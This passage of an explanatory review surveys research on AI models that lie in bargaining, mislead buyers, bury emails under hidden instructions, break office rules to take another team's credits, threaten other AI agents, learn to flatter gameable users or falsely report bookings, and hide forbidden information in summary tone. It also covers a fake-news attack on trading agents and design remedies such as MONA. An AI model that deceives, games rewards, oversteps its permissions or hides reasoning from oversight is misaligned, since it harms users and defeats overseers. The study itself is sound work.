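Most of the trading agents in those simulated markets started with no learned behavior, so the reward shaped nearly everything they did. A language model has already learned from a vast amount of human writing, including sales talk, bluffs and fraud, and its developers have usually trained it to be honest and to refuse some requests. The identity of the model might therefore predict manipulation better than the task's reward does.

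### Six models in six environments

Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, tested six models (Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, xAI's Grok 4, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V4 Pro) in 13,590 scenarios drawn from six environments:

- **Bargaining.** Two copies of a model split 100 tokens in proportion to the valuations they state. Overstating one's true valuation by more than 10% counts as a lie.
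- **Debate.** The model argues the false side of a factual question, and the score depends on how far three jurors, also language models, move towards it.
- **Village Commons.** Six agents contribute to a shared fund. The score is the share of its tokens that the model keeps.
- **Sales.** A scripted buyer asks five factual questions. The score is the share of misleading or false answers.
- **Committee.** The model secretly favours one candidate, and the score is how much it overrates that candidate.
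- **Inbox Triage.** The model sorts a manager's email under a hidden instruction to play down one topic. The score is how much more often it misdirects important messages on that topic than other important messages.

In each environment, the researchers varied the *framing* (five wordings, from banning manipulation to permitting it), the *incentive* (three levels of stated reward or penalty) and the *difficulty* (three levels of how hard it is to succeed honestly). The table shows how strongly each factor affected the score, averaged over the models and ignoring whether the score rose or fell. The scores use different units, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

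| Environment | Framing | Incentive | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 0.112 | 0.250 | 0.034 |
| Debate | 0.007 | 0.014 | 0.056 |
| Village Commons | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.023 |
| Sales | 0.026 | 0.010 | 0.087 |
| Committee | 0.327 | 0.181 | 0.603 |
| Inbox Triage | 0.104 | 0.079 | 0.017 |

In Bargaining, no model lied when the prompt required honesty. With no instruction about honesty, lie rates ranged from 1% for Llama to 47% for Gemini. When the prompt called misrepresentation a legitimate tactic, they ranged from 30% for Claude to 59% for GPT-5.5. In Village Commons, Grok kept none of its tokens when the prompt banned deception and 96% under the most permissive wording, although that wording didn't just permit deception but instructed the model to maximise its tokens "through deception". None of these wordings changes the payoffs, so a forecast based only on payoffs would miss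 their effect.

In Bargaining, an agent with a true valuation of 1 and an honest partner with a valuation of 100 gets about 1 token by telling the truth, 50 by claiming 100, and nearly all the tokens by claiming a trillion. The researchers subtracted a penalty of 0, 80 or 250 for misstatement, and chose the largest so that lying could never leave the agent better off. At 250, five of the six models almost stopped lying, as expected from a calculation of the best policy, but Llama's lie rate hardly changed.

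In the other environments, the incentive was only a sentence, such as one telling the model that sales were its primary performance measure. Zaman and colleagues conclude that such sentences have no effect unless they change the payoffs. Their Committee results don't fit this conclusion well, because the incentive there was also only a sentence and had a sizeable effect. The models were also told of the Bargaining penalty only in text. A simpler explanation is that the penalty changed which answer was best, while most of the other sentences repeated a goal the model already had.

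**Difficulty.** In Sales, higher difficulty meant a worse product, so honest answers were more likely to lose the sale. DeepSeek's rate of misleading answers rose about five times as steeply with difficulty as GPT-5.5's. Part of any such rise occurs because a seller with a worse product has more to hide. The Committee results are harder to interpret because, at the highest difficulty, the favoured candidate is weak and none of the rivals are. Some of the change in the rating gap may therefore come from honest judgements of quality.

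The researchers attribute the pattern in the table to the kind of deception involved. Difficulty matters most when a model misrepresents facts, as in Debate, Sales and Committee, and least when it misrepresents what it will do. They developed this explanation on the first five environments, then correctly predicted the result for Inbox Triage, registering the prediction before running it. The evidence is still thin, because the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant after accounting for there being only six environments (*p* = 0.106).

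Difficulty may also have had little effect in these three environments because it hardly changed how much manipulation paid on average. In Village Commons, difficulty set whether the fund was multiplied by 1.2, 1.5 or 1.8 before being divided among six agents, so contributing a token cost the contributor 0.80, 0.75 or 0.70 tokens. In Bargaining, difficulty was the gap between the two true valuations. A wider gap gives the agent with the low valuation more to gain from lying and its partner less, but the two possible gains always add up to 100 tokens. In Inbox Triage, difficulty was the number of messages on the sensitive topic, which doesn't change what hiding each one is worth.

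Manipulation rose where it was more useful in the two clearest cases, unpunished lies in Bargaining and bad products in Sales. But the Bargaining score doesn't require anyone to be misled. A formula divides the tokens, so an inflated claim benefits the agent making it even if the partner sees through it. In one published transcript, an agent with a valuation of 1 told its partner that its true valuation was below 10. The partner proposed that both state 80, and the agent agreed. The scoring rule counts this as a lie, but it isn't manipulation by the general definition.

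### Does the model or the task predict better?

Zaman and colleagues ranked the models in each of the first five environments by how much they manipulated under the permissive wording. They compared each pair of rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree, −1 when one reverses the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated. The ten correlations ranged from −0.60 to 0.52 and averaged 0.055. The most manipulative model in Debate was the least manipulative in Sales.

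Correlations between rankings of only six models are noisy. If the rankings were unrelated, a single correlation would typically be about 0.45 away from zero, and an average of ten about 0.14. The result is therefore evidence against a strong general tendency to manipulate, but a weak one is still possible. Debate is a questionable measure of willingness to manipulate, because every model had to argue the false side and was scored on how persuasive it was. The four correlations that involve Debate average −0.25, and the other six average 0.26.

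Even a correlation of zero would not show that structure determines behaviour. Suppose three models manipulate in 80%, 81% and 82% of cases in one environment, and in 5%, 6% and 4% in another. The models rank differently in the two environments, but if we knew the average for each environment, we could predict every model's rate to within one percentage point. Now suppose the rates are 10%, 50% and 90% in one environment and 50%, 90% and 10% in the other. The rankings change in the same way, but knowing the environment no longer helps, because the average is 50% in both. To forecast a model's behaviour, we would have to know how that model behaves in that environment.

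The published lie rates for Bargaining, 30 averages covering each model under each wording, allow a more direct comparison. The wording accounts for 56% of the variation among them and the model for 29%. If we leave out the wording that bans lying, under which every rate is zero, the model accounts for 57% and the wording for 29%. Whether the model or the wording better predicts the lie rate therefore depends on how widely the wordings vary.

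In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko tested whether ten models would break a stated rule to finish an office task, for example by taking another team's cloud-computing credits without approval. This is not manipulation of another agent, but the environment's structure and the model's identity both mattered here too. The models broke the rules in 86 of 1,680 runs. Two Gemini models did so in about 17% of their runs, compared with 2% for the other eight. The rate was about 10% on three of the seven tasks and 1.4% on the other four. Blocking the honest way to finish the task raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, while telling the model that success was critical had no comparable effect.

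Within a single environment, behaviour can depend mainly on which model is acting. In *coercion and deception in ai to ai management*, one model had to get work out of another without any stated authority over it. Four models from developers other than Anthropic made existential threats in 89 of 120 conversations, while two Anthropic models went no further than describing the task differently. A threat is coercion rather than deception, though it may also be a bluff when the model making it has no authority. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested 24 models on 904 scenarios in six categories, including honesty and non-manipulation. Even the best models had weaknesses in particular categories, so a model that behaves well overall may still behave badly on some kinds of task.

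### Training on people's approval

These tests measure how models behave after training. Training experiments can show whether a reward creates manipulation that wasn't there before, so they provide direct evidence about the premise that a capable optimizer gets close to the best policy.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small version of Meta's Llama 3 on simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In each round the model talked to these users, and an algorithm then made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely. The model had already been through safety training, and at the start it behaved well in nearly every setting.

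In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rated it highly if it encouraged them. Within a few rounds, the chatbot learned to do so. When only 2% of users were *gameable*, meaning that a harmful reply could win their approval, it learned to encourage those users and give the others sound advice. It told them apart by what the prompt revealed about their character, even when the prompt didn't describe anyone as gullible.

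In this setting, the person who supplies the reward is also the person the model can influence, and the model can see who is easily influenced. Suppose every approved reply scores 1 and every other reply −1. Giving everyone sound advice then averages 0.96, while encouraging the gameable 2% and advising the rest averages 1. The whole gain comes from conversations with gameable users, where switching from advice to encouragement raises the score by 2. The learner therefore gets a clear signal, whereas a gain of 0.04 spread over all conversations might be lost in the noise.

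Another setting tests the effect of hidden information alone. When a booking tool failed without the user seeing it, the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. The researchers tried to prevent this by filtering out training conversations that another language model judged harmful. The model trained on the filtered data stopped lying but began to talk users out of booking. Like Byrd's spoofing detector, the filter discouraged only the behaviour it detected.

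Mixing in safety data did little to reduce harmful advice in the therapy setting, even when safety data made up 75% of the training data. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not distinguish the model trained with 2% gameable users from the original model. Training on conversations of up to ten turns was unstable and did not increase harmful behavior compared with training on one or two turns, so the experiments don't settle whether longer planning leads to more manipulation.

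The users were also language models, and the researchers decided what these simulated users would reward. The experiments therefore show that training leads agents to manipulate users when doing so earns approval, but not how often manipulation earns higher ratings from real users.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied a setting where honest and dishonest messages could both win. They trained two small models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each of 1,024 products, candidates or news stories, the model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people chose the one they preferred. The researchers then trained the model on the winning message. In a second method, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. The researchers prompted the model to stay faithful to the source.

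The headline results sound dramatic, but most of the underlying rates were low:

| Behaviour | Model | Before training | Winners only | Winners and comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| Misrepresentation in sales | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Added figures in campaign statements | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| Added figures in campaign statements | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
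| Added figures in social posts | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| Added figures in social posts | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

The abstract reports a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, or about three more deceptive pitches in 1,024, alongside a 6.3% increase in sales, but the sales increase came from a different training method. The 188.6% rise in social media disinformation is for Qwen, whose rate went from 1.66% to 4.79%, while Llama's rate fell. The disinformation test checked only for figures that were not in the source, so it would count a harmless added number and miss a false claim that contained no figures.

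The audience also affected the results. When El and Zou described its members only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city, on average election disinformation did not change, but misrepresentation in sales still rose by 18%.

These experiments test what happens when an audience chooses between messages without seeing the source. They don't isolate competition between firms, because the two messages came from the same model, and a monopolist that kept its more popular drafts would produce the same training data. In a test with real people, the trained Llama's pitches won 56.2% of 925 choices. The pitches were evidently more persuasive, but this doesn't show that false claims made them so.

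The effects were much smaller than in the therapy experiment, as a structural account would predict. Gameable users approved of little except encouragement, but a seller can often win with a better-written honest pitch and so has less to gain from lying. Payoffs may not fully explain the difference, though, because one experiment used several rounds of training and the other used a single pass.

### A language model as an instrument

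In Byrd's social-feed experiment, the language model only wrote posts expressing the mood the learning agent had chosen, and had no goal of its own. The posts conveyed only that mood to the other trader. The learning agent's profit rose by about 50%, though the evidence for this is thin.

The posts didn't need to be convincing or even coherent, because the other trader used a program that labelled each one positive, neutral or negative. One post described betting heavily on a price fall while waiting for the price to bounce. The division of labour also makes the language model less likely to refuse, because it received an ordinary request for a post with a certain mood that didn't reveal the mood was chosen for profit.

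Fake news can also mislead traders that are language models. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, describe an attack that generated fake financial news and refined it based on the trading agent's reactions. Of the fake items, 69% reached the agent's decision and 26.7% changed the trade.

### Habits, refusals and recognised tests

A language model may bluff in a negotiation simply because people in its training text do. Changing the payoffs can test this, because a model that only imitates shouldn't respond to the change. Llama, the only model in Zaman and colleagues' test that didn't reason step by step before answering, was also the only one that largely ignored the Bargaining penalty. Only 1% of its lies exceeded the truth by more than 200, compared with 76% to 100% for GPT-5.5, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. Small lies are a poor way to maximise the payoff,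 since claiming 11 when both true valuations are 10 wins only 2.4 extra tokens. Claude's lies were mostly small too, although it responded to the penalty. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues included a version of each task in which the shortcut was permitted but useless. An agent that takes it anyway is probably doing so for some reason other than its usefulness.

Safety training can hide an environment's incentive to manipulate. Claude played down almost no messages in Inbox Triage, whatever the wording, so its results are little evidence of whether doing so would have benefited it. Safety training also differs between versions of a model. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* repeated a test of whether models will try to persuade people of harmful things, and found that newer GPT and Claude models had improved while Gemini had become worse. Further training may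 also remove a model's refusals, as happened with the therapy chatbot.

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would, or worse if it takes the scenario for a game in which deception is part of its role. Zaman and colleagues didn't measure how often this happened, which makes GPT-5.5's behaviour in Inbox Triage hard to interpret. It played down the sensitive topic slightly when the prompt hinted that it should, but not when the prompt openly allowed it to hide messages. The open permission may have looked like a test or resembled the requests that safety training teaches a model to refuse, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

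## Environments built so that manipulation does not pay

If a feature of an environment causes manipulation, removing that feature should stop it. Some changes are simple. A narrower spread makes spoofing less attractive, more liquidity lowers its profit, and penalising detected spoofing discourages whatever behaviour the detector flags. Designers can also change how a benchmark counts trades, what traders can see, how votes turn into decisions, or what a learner is rewarded for. All of these changes have drawbacks, and some leave other ways to manipulate.

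### Benchmarks that cost more to move

When a benchmark counts all trades equally, a manipulator can profit by moving it with a one-unit trade if their outside position covers more units than there are trades, as in the condominium example. Weighting trades by volume can raise this threshold. If the 99 other trades are for 50 units each, the position must cover more than 4,951 units, rather than more than 100. A larger trade would move the benchmark further, but the manipulator's cost would rise at least as fast.

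In *Robust benchmark design*, Duffie and Dworczak (2021) treat a benchmark as an estimate of an asset's fair value, based on the trades of people who may profit from moving the benchmark. They derive the best weights within a restricted class of rules and identify the only linear rule that withstands a certain form of collusion. Their analysis supports the volume-weighted average price, which is already in common use. *Principal Trading Arrangements*, which studies contracts between a client and a dealer, also finds that volume-weighted prices are the best choice under some conditions, while contracts based on the price at the end of the trading window generally are not.

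Jarrow and Li (2022) reach the opposite conclusion, that volume weights encourage manipulation by a large trader and equal weights discourage it. The disagreement may depend on what the benchmark averages. Suppose it averages ten periods, each with 500 units traded at 100, and a manipulator buys another 500 units in one period, pushing that period's price to 110. The benchmark rises to 101 with equal weights but to 101.82 with volume weights, because the manipulator's purchases give the distorted period more weight. Volume weights are therefore risky when one trader can dominate a period, though equal weights are still risky when anyone can add a tiny trade.

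Neither kind of weighting helps much against two accomplices who trade with each other at a false price, since one gains what the other loses. Giving small trades little weight also discards whatever information they contain.

### Hiding part of the order book

*A Cloaking Mechanism to Mitigate Market Manipulation*, by Wang, Vorobeychik and Wellman, simulates an exchange that hides the best few price levels on each side of the order book. A spoofer who wants others to see an order must then place it further from the current price. In the simulation, 64 ordinary traders chose whether to use the order book, and one other trader chose whether to spoof.

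Hiding price levels made spoofing less common in most of the equilibria and eliminated it in some. These markets differed only in the visibility of the orders, so this is good evidence that visibility was a cause. When the asset's value changed slowly or moderately, hiding one or two levels also left ordinary traders better off than a fully visible book did. When the value jumped a lot, hiding levels left them worse off, because hidden orders were often out of date by the time they became visible. Hiding four levels could greatly reduce the number of traders who used the book.

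The researchers then let the spoofer send small test orders to find out where the hidden bids were. Given enough attempts, the spoofer earned significantly more in all ten equilibria they examined. Wang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the effort and risk exceed the gains, partly because so many test orders would make the spoofer easier to catch. But the simulation has no regulator, so a program trained in it would learn to send test orders.

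### Limits on orders and cancellations

An exchange or broker can also reject orders before they reach the market. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) compared several such limits in a simulator. One applies to each order separately. Another caps the total size of a trader's unfilled orders on one side of the book, relative to the normal depth at the best price. A third blocks new orders from traders who have recently cancelled more than 90% of their orders.

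An automated search found strategies that raised no alerts and still gained from moving prices. The table shows how much better these strategies did when prices responded to displayed orders than when they did not. The unit is one price tick on one lot.

| How prices respond to displayed orders | No limits | Limit per order | Total capped at twice normal depth | Total capped at normal depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
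| Strongly | 9.78 | 8.24 | 6.14 | 3.32 |
| As estimated for Microsoft | 2.84 | 3.14 | 2.68 | 1.37 |
| As estimated for Intel | 2.00 | 2.68 | 2.00 | 1.10 |

A cap can't increase the best possible gain, so the rises in the third column mean the search missed better strategies. Larger searches suggest the looser cap removes about 40% of the gain and the tighter one about 60 to 67%. These figures are rough because the researchers chose the best scores after seeing the test results.

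The strategies lost money overall because they paid the spread on every real trade. Moving the price only reduced the loss, so the strategies would appeal mainly to someone who had to trade anyway.

The tighter cap shut large market makers out almost entirely. Under the looser cap, a large market maker lost 9% of its volume, because of the limit on cancellations rather than the cap. When the language model Claude Sonnet 5.5 acted as a market maker, the limits reduced its two-sided trading by about 15%, mostly by restricting how many prices it could quote at. Some honest traders also gained from the price response, one of them more than any strategy in the table, so a cap takes away some legitimate gains too.

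Nandi and colleagues also show why a fall in alerts is poor evidence that a limit works. One of their alerts triggers only when displayed orders are at least three times normal depth. A limit that keeps displayed orders below twice normal depth prevents that alert, whatever the trader does.

In a separate simulation with more than 1,000 interacting traders, displayed orders totalling six times normal depth moved the price no further than orders equal to normal depth. If real markets behave this way, a cap on order size removes less of the gain from manipulation than the table suggests.

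### Votes

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s, limits what redesign can achieve. It covers any rule that picks a single winner from voters' rankings without using chance, provided that at least three candidates can win and voters may rank them in any order. Under such a rule, either the same voter always decides the result, or a voter can sometimes get a better result by submitting a false ranking.

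For example, suppose the candidate with the most first-place votes wins. A and B have 43 each, and another 15 voters rank C first, B second and A last. Ties go to A, so A wins if everyone votes honestly. Any one of those 15 voters can make B win by falsely ranking B first. With only two candidates, majority rule gives voters no reason to lie, because a false vote can only help the candidate they like less.

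The theorem establishes that some voter can gain by misreporting in at least one situation, but not how often such situations arise or whether voters would recognise them. Designers can prevent such gains when preferences have a simple structure. Suppose three people are choosing a room temperature, and each is less happy the further the result is from their favourite. If their favourites are 18, 20 and 23 degrees and the rule picks the middle one, the person who wants 23 gains nothing by asking for 30, since the middle is still 20. Asking for less than 20 would only lower the result. This method doesn't work for elections in which voters may rank the candidates in any order.

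### How size dilutes influence

When a designer can't eliminate gainful misreporting, it may be enough to make the gain very small. Azevedo and Budish (2017), in *Strategy-proofness in the Large*, define a standard for this. Let φₙ(*t*, *m*) be what a participant can expect after reporting preferences *t*, when there are *n* participants and the others' reports are independent draws from a distribution *m*. Let *u* be how much a participant whose true preferences are *t* values the result. The standard requires that, for every *m* that gives each possible report some chance and for every ε > 0,

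*u*(φₙ(*t*, *m*)) ≥ *u*(φₙ(*t*′, *m*)) − ε

for every false report *t*′ once *n* is large enough. In other words, lying gains at most ε in a large enough market.

In one example auction, all winners pay the same price. It is the highest price at which bidders want at least as many units as are for sale. Bids must be $5 or $10. You want two units and value each at $10. Each of the other bidders wants one unit and is equally likely to bid $5 or $10. The number of units for sale is one more than half the number of other bidders. You could bid $10 for each of your two units, or pretend to want only one in the hope of lowering the price.

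| Other bidders | Chance that asking for one lowers the price | Average gain from asking for two | Average gain from asking for one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | $0 | $1.25 |
| 10 | 20.5% | $1.72 | $1.88 |
| 100 | 7.8% | $3.82 | $2.30 |
| 10,000 | 0.8% | $4.88 | $2.48 |

Asking for only one unit means giving up the second, which is worth $5 to you whenever the price would have been low anyway. The chance of lowering the price is high enough to make up for this loss in a small auction, but not in a large one.

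Having many bidders doesn't remove the incentive to underbid if a bidder can gain without influencing the price. In a pay-as-bid auction, winners pay what they bid. If you value a unit at $10 and expect a bid of $6 to win, bidding $6 instead of $10 saves you $4, however many others take part. In a uniform-price auction, all winners pay the same price. Consistent with this difference, Azevedo and Budish cite studies of government bond auctions that found considerable underbidding in pay-as-bid auctions but almost none in uniform-price auctions, even with as few as 13 bidders.

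Any mechanism provably meets the standard if no participant ever prefers another's result to their own. The largest possible gain from lying then shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of participants, so reducing it tenfold takes about a hundred times as many people. The guaranteed rate is slower for mechanisms in which participants envy each other only because of the luck of a lottery.

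The standard also assumes that participants don't know exactly what others will report. Suppose an auction has two units per bidder, and you know that everyone else will ask for exactly two at $100. You can then lower the price to zero by asking for one, no matter how large the auction is. A trader with a fifth of the market also remains important even when thousands of small traders join.

In large markets, a mechanism can meet the standard while giving up little. Azevedo and Budish show how to convert many mechanisms that reward strategic reports into ones that meet it. Participants report their true preferences, and the new mechanism uses those reports to estimate the overall distribution of preferences. It then plays the old mechanism's equilibrium strategy for each person. Because the new mechanism does the strategic calculation for them, participants gain little by misreporting their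 preferences.

### Objectives that ignore influence on people

Changing the training objective can remove an incentive to manipulate even if the environment stays the same. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) begins with parts of the world that are easy to manipulate and hard to write a good reward for, such as a user's political beliefs, and calls them *delicate*. A market price can also be delicate, because deliberately influencing it may be illegal.

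Let *Z* be the delicate part and *a* an action. An ordinary learner maximises expected utility when *Z* responds to *a*. The path-specific objective instead uses the value *Z* would have had under some default action. The learner still gets credit for its other effects but none for changing *Z*.

In the earlier recommender example, the polarising post got 2.9 more clicks than the balanced one only because it changed the user's opinions. A recommender with the path-specific objective gets no credit for that change, so it chooses the balanced post. Similarly, a spoofer with this objective would get no credit for changing other traders' beliefs, so spoofing would bring only costs.

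Farquhar and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation where users become more interested in whatever they see. The new objective slowed the change in users' preferences without much loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time. But preferences still changed, and they changed even when the recommendations were random. Removing the incentive to manipulate therefore protects the delicate part of the environment, here users' preferences, only if that part is fairly stable when nobody is trying to change it.

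Designers must also estimate what would have happened under the default action. Experiments can't establish this beyond a single step without further assumptions, though a good simulator can. The objective may also make the learner ignore real drawbacks of its actions. A trading program that ignored how its purchases affect other traders' beliefs would probably buy too fast and pay too much.

### Rewarding one step at a time

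Many manipulations take several steps, and the early ones are worthwhile only because of the later ones. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) trains an agent by scoring each action only on its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement, made without seeing the outcome, of how useful the action looks for the future. The agent can still follow long plans, but training rewards only the plans that the overseer expects to work.

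In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct but very easy tests, which poor code could pass. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests and higher on a separate set of good ones. In another experiment, the model summarised loan applications and then decided on them from its summaries alone. The researchers built the data so that an applicant's nationality perfectly predicted the right answer, but they penalised any mention of it. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning hid nationality in the tone of its summaries and used it in its decisions. The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without using nationality.

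Spoofing in Cartea and colleagues' model also takes two steps, a large order and then a trade on the other side. A MONA learner would get no credit for the large order's effect on the later trade unless the overseer approved of it. But some simulators let an agent place a spoof and a real order in one action, and MONA can't prevent manipulation that is rewarded within a single step. For the same reason, it wouldn't have stopped the therapy chatbot from encouraging users who immediately rewarded encouragement.

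The overseer's judgement must not depend on outcomes. When the researchers based approval on what a fixed copy of the model did next, the agent learned to signal nationality to that copy. Even when approval does not depend on outcomes, the agent gains by making its current action look better to the overseer than it is.

An agent trained with MONA also misses good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a winning move that experts at first took for a mistake, and an overseer would probably have rejected it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommended against using MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose failures people could usually still detect.

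### Removed or moved

Even when a training method removes a program's incentive to manipulate, the company that trains the program can still have one. A recommender that gives up 2.9 clicks per user earns less than a competitor that doesn't, so its owner has a reason to go back to the old objective unless someone makes it use the new method.

The incentive to manipulate can also move to a new signal, because people still need information. If an exchange hides its best prices, traders will look for other signs of where the price is going, and someone may gain by faking those. Whether hiding the prices helps depends on how much the new signal costs to fake. Suppose a misleading order costs 3 and earns 10. If traders start to rely on completed trades instead, and faking enough of them costs 12 for the same gain, manipulation stops being profitable even though traders can still be misled. If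 they turn to social media posts that cost 1 to fake, manipulation becomes more profitable than before. A designer therefore has to predict which signal people will rely on next as well as protect the current one.
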